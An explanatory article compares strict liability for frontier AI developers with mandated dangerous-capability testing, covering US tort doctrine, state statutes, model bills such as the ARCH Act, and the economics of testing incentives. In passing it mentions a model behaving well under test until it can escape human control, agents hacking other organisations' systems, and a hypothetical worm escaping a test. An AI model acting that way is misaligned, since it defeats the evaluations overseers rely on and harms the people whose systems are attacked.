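# Strict liability as a substitute for mandated dangerous capability testing

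## Liability after harm and testing before release

Strict liability is a rule of tort law that makes whoever causes a certain kind of harm pay for it, even if they were not careless. Dangerous capability testing checks whether an AI model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack. Lawmakers who want AI developers to be careful can mandate testing by legally requiring companies to run such tests, or submit to them, before they train, use or release a model. Lawmakers could instead make developers pay for any catastrophe their models cause. The case for this substitute rests on the expectation that a company facing such large damages would test voluntarily and hold back what it could not make safe.

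The proposal concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the usual examples. The debate is mainly about US law.

### Tort law and the blasting case

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. American judges have made most of it case by case, and each state has its own version, which its legislature can change. Tort law applies to a new activity from the day someone starts it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone, including AI developers, already owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, reports that courts have begun to hear the first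 sizeable batch of suits over general-purpose models. Some of the plaintiffs blame chatbots for suicides.

Suppose a contractor blasts rock with dynamite, and a flying stone breaks a neighbor's arm. Under negligence, the ordinary rule, the contractor pays only if the neighbor can prove the contractor failed to take reasonable care, for example by using too large a charge. Otherwise the neighbor bears the loss. Under strict liability, the neighbor needs to prove only that the blast caused the injury. American courts apply strict liability to blasting because they class it as abnormally dangerous, meaning that it is uncommon and stays highly risky even when people do it carefully. They also apply it to people who keep pet tigers.

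The neighbor can recover two kinds of damages. Compensatory damages cover the loss, which here means the roof, the medical bills and the missed wages. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter, and courts ordinarily reserve them for conduct worse than carelessness. A contractor who knew the charge was too big for the site and fired it anyway could have to pay them.

Products liability is another set of rules for those who make or sell defective products. If the dynamite went off early because of a fault at the factory, the neighbor might sue the manufacturer. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe products liability as a mixture that varies by state, with some parts much closer to negligence, although lawyers often call it strict. Nobody yet knows whether it covers AI models. There is little case law on software, and the most common answer so far seems to be that software is not a product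 unless it comes inside a physical one.

That leaves negligence as the standard a plaintiff can count on today. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, a 2024 essay arguing for strict liability, the law professor Gabriel Weil finds negligence too narrow. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. Weil expects the same of AI cases. A court would look at whether the developer had done the customary fine-tuning and testing, and would probably never ask whether the developer should have released the model at all. A developer that completed the standard checks would then likely escape liability when a user broke through the safeguards and ran a huge scam, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were weak.

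Van der Merwe and colleagues think developers are more exposed to liability than this. They think many courts could hear suits over a developer's failure to guard against foreseeable misuse, and would let a jury decide whether the precautions were adequate. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because their misuse case involves a company that released its system without evaluating it carefully, whereas Weil's developer took all the usual precautions. The gap in negligence law is therefore widest for residual risk, the danger that remains after all reasonable precautions. With an immature technology, that could be most of the danger.

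Weil thinks judges can and should close the gap themselves by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Courts weigh factors including the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, the activity's value to society and how common it is. Few firms train frontier models, and the risks may be very large, so van der Merwe and colleagues accept that the doctrine could conceivably apply. But they point out that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and typically decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their hands, as a released model has. Advocates of strict liability would therefore be unwise to wait for the courts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has drafted a model bill.

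### How a capability test works

To test for a dangerous capability, testers pick an outcome they fear, such as an amateur growing a pathogen with a model's help, and break it down into tasks they can score. For biology, these might be questions about laboratory technique or a written protocol with an error for the model to find. For cyberattacks, the testers might set up a practice network and see whether the model can break in. They try to get the model's best performance by giving it tools and repeated attempts, and often by switching off its safeguards, since a determined user may later bring out an ability that testers would miss with less effort. They then compare the score with a threshold that the developer chose beforehand. A model that crosses it may need stronger safeguards or a restricted release, or may have to be withheld. In a related exercise, called adversarial testing or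 red-teaming, people try to make the model misbehave or get around its safeguards.

A model that breaks into the network during such a test clearly has the ability, but one that fails may still have it, because the testers' tasks and prompting may not have brought it out.

Testing also carries risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers assessing a model by prompting it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company could face a negligence suit over the test.

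### What current law requires

Congress has not required frontier developers to run these tests. In June, the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) described federal legislation as stalled while the states went ahead with their own. The November elections may have made Congress more willing to regulate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for regulation among the new members, though any bill would have to survive the veto of a president whose administration wants light regulation.

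Three states have frontier AI statutes: California (SB 53, enacted in September 2025), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026). New York's governor signed amendments in March 2026 that align the RAISE Act with California's law from January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In October, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compared the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and found that all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

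*California SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses models against them, uses outside assessors and reviews the results when deciding on release. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework. The statute does not name a particular test, set a passing score or stop a release after a bad result. Departing from the framework is a violation, so a developer must run any tests it commits to there, but it can reduce that duty by committing to less.

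The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) follows the same model with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which adds a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028. According to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), no other US jurisdiction requires such an audit. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped in negotiations under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois auditors will check developers against the developers' own standards, so they are much better placed to catch a company that skipped a test it had promised than one that promised the wrong test.

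Only the European Union directly requires the tests. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. The article does not list the tests, but a voluntary code of practice fills in much of the detail. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described the code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

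| Law | Duty to test | Outside audit | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only what the developer's own framework commits it to | None | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | None | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Yearly from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
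| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Model evaluation and adversarial testing | None in this article | "Without undue delay" | Not set in this article |

In the United States, strict liability would mostly take the place of a testing mandate that legislators might otherwise pass, since almost no such mandate exists now. The California, New York and Illinois statutes also leave plenty of room for lawsuits. Only the state attorney general can collect the penalties, and the New York and Illinois statutes create no private right to sue over a violation, but all three preserve the remedies that injured people already have under other law. Those remedies matter because the penalties are far smaller than the harms the statutes address. The statutes define a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. California's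 maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million.

### Why look for a substitute

A testing rule works only if someone knows what to look for and the test then finds it. Advocates of liability doubt both.

It is hard to know which dangers to test a general-purpose model for, because people use the same model to write software, advise patients and run errands online, and nobody can list all the ways it might hurt someone. The state statutes define catastrophic risk to cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from control. If a model helping to run a chemical plant gave a bad instruction, an engineer approved it, and the resulting explosion killed sixty people, the accident would seem to fall outside that definition. A developer could therefore follow its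 framework fully and never have tested for anything like it. The families could still sue, and under strict liability they would not have to show that the developer should have run some further test. In Weil's account, however, strict liability covers only the foreseeable harms that result from whatever makes the activity dangerous.

Tests may not find what they look for. Stanford's *AI Index 2026*, which Ramakrishnan quotes, concluded that AI capability is improving faster than the benchmarks meant to measure it. Once models score near the top of a benchmark, it cannot show how much more the next model can do. Weil also worries that a model with enough awareness of its situation could behave well until it had a chance to break free of human control, in which case a test would record the good behavior.

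Weil argues that frontier developers understand their own systems far better than any regulator does, and that a rule tied to best practice gives them little reason to use that knowledge beyond the required minimum. Anthropic supplied part of the argument in a 2024 letter opposing an earlier California bill, where it called AI safety a young field whose best practices were still a subject of original research. Weil replied that a developer can follow such practices faithfully and still release something dangerous, so its liability should not depend on whether it followed them. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who are less supportive of liability, agree that regulators may struggle to keep up with the technology and that courts can judge each case on its facts after the event.

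This is a good argument against relying on a fixed list of tests, but a weaker one for having no testing rules, because liability also works less well when the danger is unknown. A developer cannot weigh the cost of a lawsuit over a hazard it has not noticed. Weil concedes that insurers would need model evaluations to set premiums, and that courts would need risk estimates to set punitive damages. Tests would still be needed under strict liability, but the developer would choose them, decide how hard to look, and pay if it did not look hard enough.

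Strict liability would protect the public as well as a testing mandate only if several conditions held. A legislature or court must first adopt a rule that reaches frontier models. Developers must respond by looking for dangers, though Ramakrishnan expects the threat of suits to discourage them from investigating and disclosing risks. When they find a danger that no safeguard removes, they must be willing to delay or shelve the model. They must also be able to pay damages. A company that cannot pay what a court would award is judgment-proof, and any harm beyond what it can pay does not affect its finances. Some disasters would exceed any award a court could enforce, or leave no working court to make one. Weil calls the danger of such disasters uninsurable risk, and proposes that courts charge developers for it through punitive damages in smaller cases where the harm is practically compensable,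 meaning that a court can award damages and collect them. Insurers might also press developers to be safer, if they can tell a safe developer from a reckless one. Finally, injured people must be able to prove that a particular model caused their loss, early enough for the verdict to affect what developers build next.

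## What a strict liability law for frontier AI would say

The most detailed draft of a strict liability statute is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026 as a template for state legislatures. It would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity, so judges would not have to decide whether it is one. A developer would be strictly liable for any catastrophic harm its model caused. Because the bill covers development and training as well as release, it seems to apply to a computer worm that escaped during a test.

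### Who pays, and for which harm

The ARCH Act covers any company that has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure California uses, and that also develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The bill defines a frontier model as one that can work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing harm on a catastrophic scale. Developers will find it hard to dispute in court that a model could cause harm on that scale, because nobody can sue until the harm has happened.

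*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's short guide to the bill, describes the computing threshold as applying to each model. In the bill itself it applies to the company, and the difference could decide a case. A developer that has completed one training run above the threshold is also liable for its smaller models if they are dangerous enough. A company that has never completed such a run would not be liable under the bill for an equally dangerous model built with less computing power, and this situation becomes more likely as training methods get more efficient.

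Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. A developer could therefore reach the threshold without any single disaster, for instance if its chatbots gave bad medical advice that killed 100 people in separate incidents within a year. The infrastructure test has no numerical threshold. An AI agent that shut down a regional power grid for an afternoon might meet it without hurting anyone.

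Ordinary strict liability has no minimum level of harm, so a blasting contractor is liable even for one broken arm. Under the ARCH Act, if 99 people were killed with a model's help, their families would have only negligence and other existing claims, but a 100th death would bring all the deaths under strict liability. The first families to sue might have to prove other people's deaths as well as their own loss, or wait for the count to rise. The threshold excludes everyday chatbot errors, which probably makes the bill easier to pass, but it also excludes most of the mid-sized accidents on which Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends.

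Several developers may have worked on the same model. Suppose one frontier lab trains a model, another retrains it to be better at chemistry, and a terrorist uses the result to make a nerve agent. The bill makes the labs jointly and severally liable, so the victims could collect the whole sum from either one, which protects them if one lab has gone bankrupt. A lab that pays the whole sum could then recover a share from the other, according to how much each had contributed. Businesses that merely use, host or resell the model are exempt, as are universities, end users and passive investors, though they can still be sued under other law.

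The bill has a special rule for developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once the weights are public, anyone can run or modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. For five years, the developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the released model or any model derived from it. The bill's general rule has no foreseeability condition. Read literally, it would make the developer of a closed model liable even for a catastrophe nobody could have foreseen, which goes further than Weil does.

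The law applies if a victim lives in the state that passes it, if the harm happens there, or if people there can use the model. If courts let a state legislate this broadly, one large state's law could cover nearly every commercial frontier model.

### The defenses that remain

A developer could not escape liability by arguing that its model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or against its design, or by relying on terms of service that force users into arbitration or limit what they can recover. The institute's bill would also void any contract clause that requires a business customer to cover the developer's liability. Misuse by a criminal would not be a defense either, although lawyers disagree about whether developers should pay for it.

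The developer could still argue that its model did not cause the harm, that its contribution was too remote, that the harm was below the threshold, or that the plaintiffs sued more than six years after they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury. The bill does not cap damages. A state attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the harm was to critical infrastructure.

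The ARCH Act has no provision on testing. A developer would owe the same amount for a disaster whether it had tested its model for a year or never tested it at all. Testing would save a developer money only by preventing harm, which makes the bill a clear example of using liability in place of a mandate. But the bill would not repeal any mandate, because it leaves other legal claims and the powers of state agencies unchanged.

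The Future of Life Institute argues that plaintiffs should not have to prove negligence or a defect, because the evidence about design, training and safety choices is in the developers' own labs. The same problem will affect proof of causation, which the ARCH Act still requires. The institute's earlier recommendations to the Senate went further (Future of Life Institute, 2024). They proposed strict liability for the most advanced systems and, for the tier below, a presumption of negligence that a developer could rebut by showing it had been careful. The ARCH Act has no such middle tier.

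### What a court would weigh without a statute

A state court could reach much the same rule on its own. It would probably start from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow the Restatement, though it does not bind them. Its second edition lists six factors for courts to weigh in deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous: the likelihood of harm, the size of the harm, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how uncommon the activity is, whether the place is suitable, and the activity's value to the community.

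Frontier AI best fits the criteria for strict liability in two respects: the possible harm is large, and care cannot eliminate the risk. Nobody knows how to remove every dangerous ability from a general-purpose model while keeping it useful. The likelihood of harm is harder to establish. Blasting throws rock every time, and a judge can look at decades of accidents, whereas the catastrophes that worry advocates of AI liability have not happened.

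Whether the activity is uncommon depends on how a court describes it. Few companies train frontier models, but many people use them. The commentary to the Restatement's third edition gives a similar example: even if only one company transmits electricity in a town, the activity counts as common because the wires run to almost every building. A developer's lawyers would surely compare their client to the power company.

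The factor about place comes from disputes between neighbors, where it matters whether someone blasts in a city or a desert. It is little help when a model runs in a data center and the victims could be anywhere. The factor about value may hurt plaintiffs most, because a court would have to weigh a disaster of unknown probability against benefits that jurors may enjoy every day. Weil would have the court consider the particular decision to train or release a risky system, rather than AI as a whole.

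The third edition drops place and value, but it requires that the activity remain highly risky even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Someone who uses a model to make a weapon is not taking reasonable care, so the test suits an accident or a model that escapes control much better than misuse. The ARCH Act's findings avoid most of these problems by listing only grave risk, the limits of care, and the concentration of the activity in a few companies that profit from it.

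A court ruling would also come late, because a judge can decide only the case at hand. The first developer found strictly liable would learn of the rule after the harm, and a ruling in one state would not bind courts in another. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in September that the common law is flexible enough for new situations, but he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

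### Liability for a defective model

Products liability depends on a defect. The main US federal bill based on it is the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*, or AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. In his office's announcement, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker.

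A toy car can be defective because the factory left out a screw, because the design includes a sharp edge, or because the box lacks a necessary warning. Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so a manufacturing defect like the missing screw has no obvious equivalent. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) notes that the AI LEAD Act has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. The Act instead allows claims for damages based on careless design, careless failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, or strict liability for a "defective condition" that makes the product unreasonably dangerous.

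To prove a defective design, the plaintiff must ordinarily show that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design. This would be fairly easy if a model without ordinary misuse filters helped someone write destructive malware. But if the developer had installed the best filters anyone knew how to build and the user got past them, the plaintiff would probably lose unless an expert could describe a safer model that was still worth having. The plaintiff does not need to show an alternative if the court finds the design "manifestly unreasonable".

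The AI LEAD Act applies the alternative-design test to claims of careless design. Under the strict route, a developer is liable for a defective condition even if it took "all possible care", but the bill does not define "defective condition", so courts would have to decide whether plaintiffs must still identify a safer design. If so, victims would still bear the residual risk, much as they do under negligence. The bill is otherwise broader than the ARCH Act. It covers any AI system, sets no minimum harm, and includes financial loss and mental anguish. It also lets plaintiffs collect from the business that deployed a system if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

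This bill defines "design" to include training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning, so careless testing counts as careless design. A product that violates an applicable safety statute is automatically defective with respect to the risks that statute addresses, while compliance is only evidence in the developer's favor. A law requiring capability tests could therefore make it easier to sue a developer that skipped them.

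The Future of Life Institute's other template, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, goes further. It defines a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. Courts have only begun to answer whether such software is a product, and the act would settle the question. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case over a minor's suicide, the court let a product liability claim against a chatbot developer go ahead, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The ruling did not decide whether the developer was liable.

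Under this template, a court deciding whether a model was defective must consider the developer's testing before release. It would look for capability evaluations, independent red-teaming, tests of human control under realistic conditions, and new tests after any major change to the model. The developer must keep its results for at least six years. If it cannot produce them, the court may assume that they would have hurt its case. Following industry practice or a government regulation would not by itself shield a developer from liability. The bill doesn't require companies to run any tests, but it gives judges a fairly full list of those a careful company would run. It also extends liability to distributors and deployers, whom the ARCH Act exempts.

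### Strict liability with a cap

The ARCH Act is based on the claim that no insurer could absorb the harm a frontier model might cause. Cristian Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has proposed a form of liability that insurers could absorb. In a 2024 workshop paper that draws on the rules for nuclear power, Trout argued that frontier developers should bear strict, limited and exclusive liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout again concludes that no-fault or exclusive liability would suit insurance best.

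"Limited" means the law caps what the developer owes. "Exclusive" means victims can claim only from the developer, even if a hospital or bank that used the model was also at fault. An insurer then knows the most it could lose and does not have to guess how a court would divide the damages among dozens of companies. The developer would have to buy the insurance.

If liability were capped at $10 billion and an accident cost $50 billion, victims or taxpayers would bear the other $40 billion. The developer would have no financial reason to take a precaution that would have cut the loss to $20 billion. A company with only $10 billion in assets would have no financial reason to take it even without a cap, so a cap weakens the incentive only if it is lower than what the developer could pay. Making the developer exclusively liable would also give the hospital or bank using the model less reason to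 use it carefully.

### What Congress might make developers pay for

The Trump administration favors liability too, but mostly under existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that current liability rules would work better than new ones. The legal experts Eastland interviewed were doubtful, partly because it is still unclear whether the developer or the user should pay when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, does damage. Several agents have recently broken into other organizations' computers. In one incident, about a thousand OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

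The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, requires proof of intent, which is difficult when no person told the agent to hack anything. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human without anyone being liable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would amend that law. According to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage.

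This is a fault rule, since a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing. It may be narrower than negligence, because Roll Call describes the developer's offense as reckless design, which is harder to prove than carelessness. On 葉's account, a test that revealed hacking skills would show that the developer knew about them, but skipping the test would be a poor defense if a reasonable company would have run it. Early October reports differ on whether the bill had been introduced. Graham (2026) reported that it had in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, while LaCasse described only plans to introduce it in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

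Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted a proposal closer to true strict liability. Her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make developers pay for harm their agents cause even if the developers took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that the act would make suing easier for third parties. Trahan released it on October 7 as a discussion draft, a version that lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Ohm's proposal to the Senate subcommittee falls between the CLAIM Act and the ARCH Act in one respect. It would apply strict liability to cyber incidents that cause serious injury or death, without requiring a hundred victims.

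| Design | Trigger | What the plaintiff must prove | Who pays | Cap on damages | Does testing affect liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage | The model caused the harm, and the harm reached the threshold | Frontier developers, jointly | None | No |
| Court ruling on abnormally dangerous activity | Harm from the danger that makes the activity abnormal | Causation, after persuading the court to classify the activity this way | Whoever carries on the activity | None specific to AI | No, once the court has classified the activity |
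| AI LEAD Act | Any covered harm from an AI system | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defective condition, plus causation | Developer, and in some cases deployer | None | Yes, under the careless-design route |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Harm from a defective frontier model | A defect, plus causation | Developers, distributors and deployers, jointly | None | Yes, courts must consider it |
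| Trout's proposal | An event that causes catastrophic loss or easily could have | Causation | Developer only, through compulsory insurance | Yes | No |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Hacking by an AI agent | For developers, actual or expected knowledge of the hacking ability and a lack of reasonable safeguards | Developers and operators | None announced | Yes, as evidence of what the developer knew |
| CLAIM Act draft | Harm by an AI agent | Causation, without proof of carelessness | Developers | None announced | No, since reasonable care is no defense |

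## Whether the prospect of paying makes developers test

The ARCH Act could replace a testing mandate only if developers found that testing saved them money. Long before frontier AI, economists and lawyers studied whether liability leads companies to test their products, mostly looking at chemicals, drugs and household products. They disagree, largely because a company's own test results can later help its victims in court.

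### How much care a developer buys

The standard economic model of accidents, which Shavell sets out in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), starts with a company deciding how much to spend on precautions. Call that spending x. For an AI developer it might pay for misuse filters and staff to monitor them. Let p(x) be the chance that the model causes harm at that level of spending, and H the size of the harm in dollars. Under strict liability the developer pays for both the precautions and the harm, so its expected cost is

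x + p(x)H

and it picks the x that makes this sum smallest. Each extra dollar of care usually buys less safety than the one before. The developer therefore stops where one more dollar of care would save exactly one dollar in expected damages.

Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion in harm and the developer would have to pay for all of it. Without precautions, the chance of an accident is 4%, so the developer expects to pay $40 million. Spending $10 million on precautions lowers the chance to 2%, for a total expected cost of $30 million. Spending $20 million lowers it only to 1.5%, for a total of $35 million. The developer therefore spends $10 million. This is also the cheapest choice for society, because the developer's total includes the full cost of both precautions and accidents.

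A negligence rule can lead to the same choice. If courts expected a developer to spend $10 million on care, one that spent that much would owe no damages, while one that spent nothing would still expect to pay $40 million. The two rules differ when nobody yet knows how dangerous the model is, because under negligence a court has to decide what the developer should have found out.

### A test as something to buy

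A developer will pay for a capability test if the information it provides is worth more than the test costs. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, releasing it carries a 5% chance of causing $20 billion in harm. Removing the danger completely costs $60 million, and a perfectly accurate test costs $5 million.

If the developer releases the model untested, its expected liability is 10% of 5% of $20 billion, or $100 million. It could apply the fix without testing, for $60 million. Or it could test first and fix the model only if necessary, which costs $5 million for the test plus a 10% chance of spending $60 million, for an expected total of $11 million. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm will test, and would do so even if the test cost $50 million.

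| Developer's choice | Expected cost if all victims can recover | Expected cost if one victim in ten can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | $100 million | $10 million |
| Fix without testing | $60 million | $60 million |
| Test, then fix if dangerous | $11 million | $11 million |

The result changes if only one victim in ten could win in court, as the last column shows. Untested release would then cost the developer $10 million and testing would still cost $11 million, so it would not test. The public would face the same $100 million in expected harm as before. A developer that already knew its model was dangerous would still pay for the fix, because releasing it unfixed would cost $100 million in expected damages. With these figures, whenever victims can recover between 6% and 11% of the harm, the developer would fix a danger it knew about but would not pay to look for one.

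An unreliable test matters less than one might expect. If the test missed half of all dangerous models, the expected cost of testing would be $58 million, mostly damages for harm from the models it missed. If it missed many more, the developer would save money by fixing every model without testing. That would protect the public just as well, provided some fix works on any model.

Shavell (1992) studied the general problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Shavell showed that strict liability leads companies to gather the socially optimal amount of information and then to take the right amount of care. As in the simple model, this is because whatever the information saves society in precautions and accidents, it also saves the company. Under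 negligence, the result depends on whether courts judge only the precautions a company took or also ask whether it should have investigated. In another 1992 paper, Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can make companies spend too much on information, because those that meet the legal standard owe nothing.

The result holds for a company that is indifferent to risk and has no insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle instead model a cautious company that can buy insurance. If the company does not know whether its product is dangerous, it can insure at an average price, but if it investigates first, it may learn that it has to pay the higher price for dangerous products. It may prefer to avoid that risk by not investigating, even when investigating would cost nothing and the company is strictly liable. The effect should be weaker for a large company with many shareholders, which has less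 reason to fear a single bad result. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also assume that courts make no mistakes and that the company can afford the largest award.

### What a company does with bad results

A developer that tests might still keep the results to itself. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines whether the law should make companies publish what they learn about their products. In its model, each company can pay to find out how much harm its product causes.

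Suppose first that the firm is not liable for the harm. If disclosure is voluntary, it publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers become wary of silent firms, but they cannot tell whether a firm is hiding a bad result or never did the research. If disclosure is mandatory, a bad result reduces the firm's sales, so fewer firms pay for research. Mandatory disclosure can therefore leave the public with fewer results, and Polinsky and Shavell show that either the voluntary or the mandatory rule could serve the public better. The same is true under negligence, because in their model firms take the required care and so never owe damages.

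Under strict liability, customers who expect full compensation do not mind how risky the product is. A bad test result therefore no longer drives them away, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. The firm still wants the information so that it can learn its future costs and set its price accordingly.

Polinsky and Shavell find that strict liability gives firms an incentive to learn about risk, but that the incentive may be too weak or too strong. They expect it to be too weak, since the firm keeps only part of the benefit when better information leads to better prices. If demand is linear, the firm keeps exactly half. This is less favorable than the 1992 result because they assume the firm chooses its precautions before it learns about the risk, so the information can change only the price. A developer that tests a model early enough to fix it is closer to the 1992 case.

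Polinsky and Shavell's argument raises a doubt about California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but largely lets them choose the tests. In their model, requiring disclosure while leaving research voluntary discourages research if there is no strict liability. They say that requiring disclosure would do no harm if a regulator could also order exactly the right research, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. For example, US rules make bicycle manufacturers test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one.

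The argument that strict liability will make developers test applies only partly to AI catastrophes. It assumes that the victims are customers, who can read a disclosure and decide not to buy. Someone killed by a pathogen that a stranger made with a model's help would have had no such choice. The argument also assumes that each firm sells a different product, so one firm's discovery reveals nothing about another's product. Frontier models are similar enough that a way around one developer's safeguards may work on its rivals' models too. Strict liability does not reward a developer for warning those rivals, although the warning could be worth more to the public than the original test.

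### Why a company might choose not to know

One argument against relying on liability is that it can discourage testing. Wagner (1997), a law professor, argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that American tort law punishes companies for researching the safety of their own chemicals. The paper concerns latent harms such as cancer, which may appear decades after exposure. To sue, the victim needs scientific evidence that the product can cause the disease, and the manufacturer is in the best position to produce it. If the manufacturer does no research, probably nobody else will, and it can generally avoid liability. If it does the research and finds a danger, it gives plaintiffs their best evidence. Even an exemplary testing program doesn't guarantee it protection.

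Manufacturers seem to have responded as this argument predicts. According to Wagner, more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce in 1997 had no toxicity research. She blames this partly on liability law and partly on failures in markets and regulation, so the figure does not measure the effect of liability alone.

Wagner distinguishes this preventable ignorance from questions that science cannot answer. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need about six million rodents, and nobody will pay for that. Similarly, AI testers cannot let an amateur make a real pathogen to see whether a model's help is enough. Wagner objects that courts treat both kinds of ignorance alike and make the victim bear the consequences of both.

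She allows an exception for harms that appear at once, or that only one substance could have caused, because victims can prove those more easily. Some AI harms would qualify. If an agent broke into a bank's computers and the bank traced the attack to a developer's servers within the hour, the developer would gain little from not having tested the model's hacking skills.

Plaintiffs can also get evidence faster than Wagner's cancer patients could. A study of whether a chemical causes cancer can take years, but an expert with access to a released model can often test its abilities in days. If a developer chose not to test its model, the plaintiffs could therefore do so after the disaster. Testing is harder if the developer used the model only internally or has since withdrawn it, and showing that a model can write malware doesn't prove that it wrote the malware in question.

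The worked example above left out the effect of test records because its fix removed the whole danger, leaving no victims who could use the report. Suppose the fix removes only half the danger, and victims have a 30% chance of recovering damages if there is no report. Releasing the model untested then costs the developer $30 million. Testing it and fixing it if necessary costs $26 million, made up of the same $11 million as before and $15 million in expected damages from the remaining danger, so the developer tests. Now suppose the report would double the victims' chance of winning to 60%. Expected damages from the remaining danger rise to $30 million, which brings the total to $41 million, and the developer does better by not testing. Yet testing would still cut the cost to society, counting all the harm, from $100 million to $61 million.

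The problem is therefore worst for residual risk, where strict liability was supposed to improve most on negligence.

Developers also learn about their models after release. Ben-Shahar shows in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* that products liability law can weaken a manufacturer's incentive to study the risks of products already in use. Heavier liability after a recall can also make manufacturers leave a product on the market longer.

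### What strict liability changes

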